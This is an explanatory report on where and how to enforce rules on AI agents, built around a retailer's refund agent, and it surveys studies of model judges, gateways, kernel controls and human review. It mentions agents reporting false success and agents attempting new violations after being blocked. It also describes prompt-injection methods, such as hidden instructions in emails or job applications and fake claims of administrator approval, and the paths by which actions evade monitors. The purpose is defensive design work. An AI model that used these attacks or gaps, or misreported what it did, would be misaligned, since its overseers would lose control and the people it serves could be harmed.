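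Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. This is a safety property, since the breach happens when the email is sent, and code can easily check the list. But whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, which in general only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can assess. Similarly, code could enforce the credible-complaint rule perfectly if credible complaints could be identified without error.

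### The price of a fallible judge

A judge of this kind usually gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. Ray shows that for any fixed set of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, which no combination of judges using only that information can beat. Adding a second model given the same chat can't get below that limit, but adding a record of the shopper's past claims might lower it.

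Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and the judge misses 5% of violations and blocks 2% of everything else. It catches 9.5 violations on average and blocks about 200 legitimate actions (0.02 × 9,990), so fewer than one block in 20 is correct. The same judge looks much better where violations are common:

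| Violations per 10,000 actions | Caught | Legitimate actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The retailer would therefore do better to use the judge on goodwill claims, where perhaps one in ten is dishonest, than on every order lookup.

A false alarm also does less harm if it only makes the agent check again. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents whose supervisor sometimes objected to correct work. Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the supervisor wrongly objected half the time, the agents lost most of the benefit of supervision but still completed at least as much as they did without it. Asking the refund agent to recheck an order record similarly does little harm compared with refusing an honest shopper a $60 refund.

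Sending doubtful cases to a person catches some errors but adds needless interruptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user's "never" rule could apply to them. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that such a rule should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent low-confidence cases to the user, needless interruptions rose to 7%, and 11% of the tools that should have been stopped still passed without review because the model had mislabelled them with high confidence.

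Ray tried to find thresholds that would guarantee a maximum miss rate for 23 judges, using 97 ordinary task instructions and 35 malicious ones. To guarantee at most 5% misses, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 known violations for that guarantee and Ray calibrated on only half of the 35. With a 10% limit, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a supervisor with more context might do better. A retailer that wants a guarantee would still need a good collection of complaints it knows to be false.

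### Blocking changes what the agent does next

These rates describe single decisions, but an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray describes two hypothetical systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one ends safely and the other proposes a new violation, so a test with blocking switched off could not distinguish them.

Ray then ran a small open model as an agent in 949 test episodes that contained attacks. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict judge reduced this to four, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the agent's success rate on its proper tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive judge blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks succeeded, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

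In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the permissive gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking changed what some agents did next, leading to attacks they would otherwise have avoided.

Running a new judge in log-only mode would show the retailer which refunds the judge would have refused, but not whether the agent would respond to a refusal by trying a gift card, misleading the shopper or passing the case to staff. The retailer can find that out by switching the judge on in simulated conversations before using it on real shoppers.

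### "You need AI to guard AI"

Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* makes the case for using models as judges. Sierra, which builds customer service agents, argues that some questions, such as whether a customer can get a refund, need context and judgement. Attackers also keep changing their methods and combining them, so a list of forbidden patterns goes out of date. Sierra concludes that "you need AI to guard AI", and uses four kinds of layer, each with its own weakness:

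- **Content** is the help articles and policies that the agent draws on. Someone may have planted instructions in them.
- **Rules and policies** are plain-English instructions in the prompt. They compete with an insistent customer for the model's attention.
- **Supervisors** are separate models that can block or rewrite a reply, or steer the agent. They catch nuances that fixed rules miss.
- **Deterministic guards** are checks without a model, such as withholding account tools until the customer has logged in. They catch only what somebody has defined.

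Sierra admits that supervisors, "as agents themselves", share some of the limitations they are meant to detect. It reports no error rates for any layer, and it sells the product it describes.

Supervisors can also check what an agent says, which a gate on payments can't do. *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025) describes how Decagon, another maker of customer service agents, has a supervisor model review each reply before the customer sees it. If the information the agent was given doesn't support the reply, the supervisor can revise it or pass the conversation on. This check might catch an agent that promises a shopper a $700 refund.

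But a supervisor that reads only the conversation may be unable to tell whether a refund went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success when the database shows otherwise. On a set of tasks in which agents only set a status field, the best model judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The retailer can instead use code to look up the payment.

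Reliability also depends on which model is the supervisor. Ray showed three judges pairs of cases that differed only in whether an instruction came from the user or from text that a tool had returned. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as worse in 96.7% of pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, not much better than guessing. In another test, Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, which raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A supervisor that reads a shopper's messages will encounter claims like that.

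### Do the checks fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous action. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block, such as deleting a production database. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models from several companies.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
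|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If *g* is the typical miss rate of one check (the geometric mean) and *P* is the share of actions that all the checks miss, then

equivalent layers = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the two models in the table, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, pairs of models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and fixed patterns plus a model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second model from another company hardly helped, as a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.26 layers.

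A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. Yang extended the fixed patterns with a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the patterns' own miss rate by a fifth. But the extended patterns caught nothing that both the original patterns and panels of three models had missed.

These figures compare checks with each other, not an agent with its supervisor. But if models from different companies miss the same dangerous actions, a false story that misleads a refund agent may well mislead its supervisor too.

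The result doesn't mean that fixed patterns are enough, since they missed 52.9% of actions from an area they weren't written for. Yang's test detected no link between the failures of patterns and models, but this doesn't establish that they fail independently. On another team's collection, where every check missed most cases, pairs of patterns and models were only about halfway to independence. No attacker adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

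One model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions instead of allowing or blocking them, while the other three each did so at most 17 times. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these answers as catches or misses. If nobody at the retailer is available to review a claim, repeated "review" answers from a supervisor add no protection.

### Tracking where data came from

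Code can sometimes avoid judging what a text means by tracking where it came from. CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, does this with two models and a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
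2. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, such as an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
3. The software that runs the program records which data each value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks those origins against a policy.

An instruction hidden in an email can change the second model's summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The policy can limit the remaining danger, for example by forbidding the program from sending anything derived from private data to a recipient who has no right to read it.

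The drawback is that the planning model has to write code to handle tool results it hasn't seen. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four others. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners may reduce the drop further.

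They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. In their demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator included a summary of the applications in its request to a third agent, which trusted the whole request and sent the data to an outsider. They solved this by passing trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with software enforcing the separation.

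On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the separation was added too. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

For the refund agent, this kind of tracking would stop a hidden instruction in a product description from triggering a payment. It helps less against a lying shopper, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and here the user is the shopper. The retailer could treat the shopper's messages as untrusted data instead, but the code could then only trace a claim to the shopper, not check whether it was true.

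### The permitted but false report

Aljumaily and colleagues tested how much an attacker can achieve when fixed code limits what a model may do. They gave two small open models 13 office and industrial tasks and placed an attacker's instructions in the material the models read. They did 156 attack runs for each combination of model and defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks that succeeded, 7-billion-parameter model |
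|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Thorough checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1% | 8% |

With the strictest gate, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the gate stopped nearly all of these proposals. Every attack that got through belonged to the same task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The gate allowed the false report because the agent had permission to write a report in that place and form. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further argument checks can't remove this weakness.

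The near-perfect result on the other tasks is partly due to the study's design, because the gate's permissions match the list that defined which actions were unauthorised. A real business would have to write those permissions itself and would probably leave gaps.

A detector model that looked for attacks did stop the false reports. Combined with the strictest gate, it reduced successful attacks to zero for both models. The larger model still completed all its ordinary tasks, but the smaller one completed only 44%, down from 71% with the gate alone. The attackers did not adapt to the detector.

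Code can check content when it has trusted facts to compare it with. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes an agent that schedules machine maintenance. A claim that a healthy machine has three cycles left can come from an approved source, through an approved tool, and still be wrong. The paper's gate checks such claims against known limits on a machine's remaining life, which never rises and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. On sensor data from healthy machines, the gate reduced a hidden attacker's reach from 52.9% to 4.6% and sent 2.7% of clean readings to a person. It still let through false entries elsewhere in a work order.

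Code has no general rule for detecting a false complaint about a kettle, but the retailer can sometimes create a record for it to check. If the retailer pays the refund only after the warehouse has scanned and inspected the returned kettle, the gate can check the inspection result instead of judging whether the customer's account is true. This requires postage and takes time, so it makes little sense for a $15 mug.

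### What people catch

Approval fatigue limits how much people catch when they are asked to make judgements that fixed code cannot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it disguised a dangerous command as a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. A model that reviewed the commands caught 89%.

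Anthropic makes the model, so it has an interest in this result. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier figures from Anthropic, in which its review system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of those in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic said at the time that the system was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

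Requests for approval are often hard to judge, even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to the retailer's staff should therefore state the amount, the order, the shopper's past refunds and the reason, all from the retailer's own records where possible.

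Letting people set rules in advance may not help them block actions they didn't ask for. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to review every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

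The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But even counting those automatic refusals, the group with rules blocked fewer unrequested actions, about 40% compared with 60%. The day was simulated, so nobody lost real money. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules.

An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's occasional mistakes. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, an attacker who can make 25 requests has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²⁵). Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent entirely under an attacker's control, with a tiring human reviewer and no gate. The agent always managed a severe action eventually. When code limited the agent to two requests, the rate fell to 37%, and with a limit of one it fell to 17%. The one-request limit also lowered the agent's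 completion rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

In the same simulation, asking a person about every severe action added no protection to the strictest gate, which had already blocked all the severe attacks. Human review helped when it covered minor actions, such as writing a report, after the agent had read untrusted material. This reduced the average harm by 62%, but required about one review request for every two ordinary tasks. The reviewer's error rate and fatigue were assumed, so the figures are illustrative and don't predict how real staff would perform.

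The retailer couldn't copy that trigger directly, because every conversation contains untrusted text from a shopper. It would have to choose cases by amount or by signs of doubt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations, where fewer requests helped only if those that remained were the important ones.

The retailer can check whether staff really review claims by recording how long they take and how often they refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. If staff approve most of the planted proposals, human approval provides very little protection.

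### Deciding whether a complaint is credible

The retailer can combine all three methods for its goodwill refunds. Code first limits what a wrong decision can cost. It keeps the total for each order under $500, sends the money only to the original payment method, and might allow each shopper no more than $150 in goodwill refunds a year. Someone who deceives every model and employee would then get at most $150 a year from each account, so the retailer would also have to watch for people who open several accounts.

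A model then judges the complaint. Code should give it facts the shopper didn't supply, such as the delivery record and earlier claims, since extra information can reduce both kinds of error. A separate supervisor model might catch some of the agent's mistakes, but Yang's results suggest it would add much less than an independent second check would.

A person takes the costly cases. Reviewing a claim that the model wants to pay is worthwhile, on money alone, if

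*p* × *r* × amount > cost of the review

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false and *r* is the chance that the reviewer notices. Suppose 5% of the claims the model approves are false and a review costs $6 of staff time. A perfect reviewer would be worth paying for claims above $120. If tired staff notice only half of the false claims, the figure rises to $240, which is more than the yearly allowance, so the retailer would do better to improve the reviews or skip them. The agent should also have a limited number of requests per order, which code counts across conversations.

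None of this protects an honest shopper whose claim the model rejects. Shoppers need a way to appeal a refusal to a person, even for small amounts. Staff should also investigate a random sample of the claims the agent paid without review, because the retailer can't learn *p* for those claims by checking only expensive or disputed cases.

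## At which point in the system should a check stand?

The retailer's yearly cap on goodwill refunds is simple enough to check in code, but someone still has to choose where that check runs. It could sit in any of five places between the model's proposal and the payment: the prompt, the harness, a gateway, the refund tool or its database, and the underlying operating system and network. The same rule can work reliably in one of these places and have no effect in another.

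### Five places for a rule

The model can apply a rule in the prompt using everything it reads, from the shopper's tone to the full returns policy. The retailer writes the rule and can change it in minutes, but the rule can't block a tool call. *SARC* (2026), a framework that matches each kind of rule to a place that can enforce it, recommends prompts for preferences about style and tone and rules them out for hard limits.

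The harness holds the conversation, the earlier tool results and the proposed call. A check there can block a call before it leaves or hold back a reply to the shopper. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who gave an agent its authority from where the content behind a call came from. A harness can track both, so it could treat a refund amount differently if it came from a document the shopper uploaded. The platform runs the harness on a hosted service, while a retailer that builds its own agent runs its own harness. A check in the harness misses much of what happens once a tool has started. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent runs a script, a check on tool calls registers the command but not the other programs the script starts.

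A gateway receives the name and arguments of each call, usually with the caller's identity. It can block the call or clean the result before the agent receives it. The platform or the retailer's security team runs the gateway separately from the agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this separation as the main attraction, because a business can apply detailed rules without modifying any agent. The gateway can also give related calls a common label, so staff can trace one request through the hundreds of calls it may trigger. But it doesn't normally receive the conversation, and it has no effect on calls that take another route.

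Code in the refund tool or its database applies to every caller, including other agents, staff and scheduled jobs. The retailer's own engineers run it, and it can look up the whole history of an order. But it usually has no information about the purpose of the call. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise one engineering project with a credential that gives it access to many. The database accepts a request for any of those projects because it can check what the credential allows but not what the agent was asked to do.

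The operating system's core, the kernel, handles nearly every file a program opens, every program it starts and every connection it makes. Whoever runs the machine can put a check there that can stop a program in the middle of its work. But when a program issues a $700 refund for a television, the kernel registers a connection to a payment service, not the refund.

### Fifteen ways for an agent to act

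In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) worked out which of an agent's actions a check can cover from each position. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a program started on the same machine, a direct network connection or work delegated to another agent. They then compared eight arrangements of controls, seven based on positions that real products use and one with no controls.

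| Arrangement | Paths it checks in every deployment, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1, with 1 more blocked |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, with 1 more blocked |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 |
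| Control in the kernel | 13 |

A gateway behind the harness's permission system adds a second check that uses its own information. It covers no additional paths, because the calls that reach it have already passed the harness.

Five paths escape every arrangement above the kernel, and no combination of those arrangements covers them:

- file or network operations that the harness's own process performs directly
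- requests to another program on the same machine, which may pass them on
- jobs handed to a scheduler to run later
- programs that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

These counts come from analysing the designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under each arrangement, without a model, so that every control faced identical behaviour. A separate sensor recorded what the kernel observed. The team compared this record with the control's own log and classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

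The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, calls to local tool servers, direct operations by the harness process and direct network connections. On those four, the arrangements above the kernel behaved as predicted. Harness permissions and a gateway from Microsoft's toolkit together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened connections or touched credentials, took effect unchecked.

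Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a kernel control that Zheng's team built. It checked seven of the 15 actions, fewer than its position in the kernel allows. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action, because a kernel control covers only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to. ActPlane and the harness-and-gateway arrangement checked 14 of the 15 actions between them, though Toyoda's team tested them separately. This result supports the team's advice to combine controls at different levels.

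The predictions for the other 11 paths remain untested. An action also counts as "checked" once a control has evaluated it, so a gateway with a mistyped limit would score as well as one with the right limit.

How much these gaps matter depends on the agent. A coding agent that can run any command may use most of the 15 paths. A refund agent with three remote tools and no way to run commands has far fewer paths, so the retailer can avoid much of the problem by not giving the agent general-purpose tools.

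### Coverage against meaning

A kernel control has the widest coverage but the least informative data. In Toyoda and colleagues' comparison, a gateway can read the full content of the few calls it receives, while a kernel control has file paths, network addresses and each program's history, but no message content. The kernel control also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the machine.

Operating systems can enforce rules quickly because the rules concern structured events. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts these rules with guardrails for agents, which often have to interpret prompts, arguments and replies in ordinary language. No formal policy language yet covers such content.

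Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and estimated how many an operating system's kernel could check. About 45% concerned events that the kernel can check, either singly or in sequence. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. The kernel could check far fewer of a retailer's refund rules, because kernel events don't include refund amounts or order dates.

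Only 26% of the rules that weren't purely about reasoning or style specified everything a check would need. "Run the tests before committing", for example, doesn't give the test command. ActPlane therefore has an agent translate such rules for its own project. The agent may add restrictions but can't weaken those loaded before it started.

ActPlane detected 77% of violations in a test on 190 recorded sequences of work, while three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts or other files, where the tool call itself looked harmless. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules. It slowed typical agent work by 1.9% and a much heavier job by up to 8.4%.

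A kernel check also needs a way to explain violations to the agent. Agents went on to comply after 31% of the violations ActPlane detected when it returned only the operating system's usual error, and after 98% when it named the rule and suggested what to do.

### Closing the other routes

A gateway's operator can't promise that no agent will refund $500 or more if refund requests can bypass the gateway. Three measures prevent such bypasses completely or almost completely.

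Network limits restrict which addresses the agent's machine can contact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on a widely used container management system. It treats the gateway as the most important control but also restricts the agents' containers to named addresses. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, a block of this kind stopped the two direct network actions that the gateway alone had missed.

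Isolation gives the agent its own container or machine, with no other programs that could relay requests. It also prevents the agent from accessing the gate's settings. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway runs in a separate security zone that holds the policies, the users' keys and the secrets for other services. The agent has no credentials to read or change them.

Narrow credentials matter most for refunds, because the payment service rejects any request without a valid one. If only the gateway holds the credential, a direct connection to the payment service cannot produce a refund, even when the network allows the connection. The credential should also be limited to the current shopper. Surapani and colleagues warn of the "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A refund agent with one credential for all shoppers could become a confused deputy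 whenever it mixes up two accounts.

Without such measures, a gateway's guarantee covers only part of what the agent can do. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their claims exclude any path that bypasses their control. They also warn that hiding a tool from the agent is not enough if the tool still accepts calls.

A rule can also fail at a point that every call passes through. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, ran one policy at four points, all using the same policy engine: inside the agent's process, at a gateway, at a network proxy and in a coding agent's built-in hook, which runs before each tool call. In all 1,865 comparisons where a point could pass on every fact in the test case, its decision matched the one made inside the agent's process. But in five further cases, an unusual input made the hook fail before it checked the policy. Under the default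 setting, the hook then counted the missed check but didn't stop the call.

The more ordinary danger is that a rule never applies. Shaw found that a list of approved destinations has no effect if the gateway hasn't been set up to report where each call is going, because the engine marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. Of 1,540 test cases, 1,195 contained something that the gateway, as tested, couldn't pass on. Most of these failures came from the test setup, but a retailer could leave out the same things when configuring its own gateways. It should therefore test each gateway with at least one call that the rule ought to refuse. Shaw both built and tested the system, and no one has yet repeated the comparison on another product.

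### Rules with memory at system level

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, tried to give a system-level check a better grasp of what an agent's commands do. Their system, built mostly at Google DeepMind, handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files and holds any outgoing network requests.
2. It records the command's requests to the operating system and summarises them as simple actions, such as copying a file or uploading it to an address.
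3. It checks those actions against the policy.
4. If the policy allows them all, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether tracks earlier events by labelling data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers into the report, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because copying the list into the report gave the report the list's "sensitive" label. Data keeps its label through any number of copies. AWS's Dogwood instead works from a log of past events and needs a separate pattern for each additional copy in the chain.

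The policy is written in Lean, which let Sistla and colleagues prove, among other things, that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, sends data labelled "secret" beyond the local network. The proofs assume that the second step correctly identified what each command did. To test that assumption, the team had an AI agent attack the system. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

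On recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration work, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope. It also stopped 4.7% of the honest runs (2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other). With the same policy in its instructions, Claude Code's auto mode, a model-based monitor, caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the honest runs.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Tether can't follow data through a database or a program left running in the background, so it has to block both entirely or ask a person. Among the remaining runs that the team could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other depended on what the content meant, such as when an agent puts harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit.

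The team also refined its 24 rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so unfamiliar work might produce more false alarms. The tracing noticeably slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues don't say by how much. They expect faster methods to replace it. For the retailer, a system like Tether would suit an agent that maintains the shop's website better than one that issues refunds, because refunds are changes to a database.

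### In the tool or at the centre

The refund function is the strongest place to enforce a limit that nobody should exceed. Every route to a payment ends there, so a check there works even if nobody has closed the other routes. The function also has the records to catch a refund split into two $400 requests. If both arrive together, it can lock the order while it handles the first.

This argument fails if the payment service also accepts requests that skip the refund function. To prevent that, the function must hold the only credential for making refunds, as a gateway would have to.

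Central checks are easier to audit, as AWS argues, and easier to change. A retailer with 30 tools, written by several teams, may find the same limit coded in three slightly different ways. If the limit is enforced at a gateway, an administrator can change it once, without waiting for a new release of each tool. The gateway can also apply the limit to any tools from outside suppliers, whose code the retailer can't edit.

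A central check can also treat agents differently. The retailer might let its refund agent pay up to the full limit and a newer agent only $50, although both use the same function. Millstone and colleagues' design supports this with a ceiling that the data owner sets.

For a retailer whose only refund tool already enforces the limit, a gateway is mainly a backup. As the retailer adds agents and tools, it can keep the absolute limits in the tools and put the rules that vary between agents in a gateway. The gateway is slower than a check inside the agent's process. On Shaw's laptop, a typical decision took 92 milliseconds in the gateway and 40 in the process.

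### Placing the refund rules

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers four tests for whether to enforce a rule while the agent is running. The event must be visible before it happens, it must be clear whether the event breaks the rule, the interruption must be tolerable, and a later review must come too late to help. The numerical refund limits pass all four. A rule about tone fails at least two, because violations aren't clear-cut and the retailer can correct a brusque agent the next day.

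| Rule | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, patient replies | Prompt | The rule needs judgement, and a lapse costs little |
| Only the signed-in shopper's records | Database, with a credential limited to that shopper | The rule protects other people, so it must hold for every caller |
| Under $500 per order, within the refund window | Refund function | The function can read the order date and all earlier refunds |
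| Money returns to the original payment method | Refund function | The function can read how the shopper paid |
| A lower limit for one agent, or a temporary stop on refunds | Gateway | An administrator can change it quickly without editing the tool |
| Goodwill refunds only for credible complaints | Supervisor model called by the harness | The decision depends on the conversation |
| No promise of a refund that hasn't gone through | Harness | Replies to shoppers don't pass through the gateway or the refund function |
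| No other route to the payment service | Network limits and credentials | The checks on amounts and dates depend on it |

The retailer doesn't control all of these places. It owns the refund function and the database, and it can usually set rules at the gateway, but on a hosted platform the vendor owns the harness. Before choosing a platform, the retailer should therefore find out whether it can run its own check on a reply before the shopper receives it. If it can't, leaving refund confirmations to ordinary code is safer.
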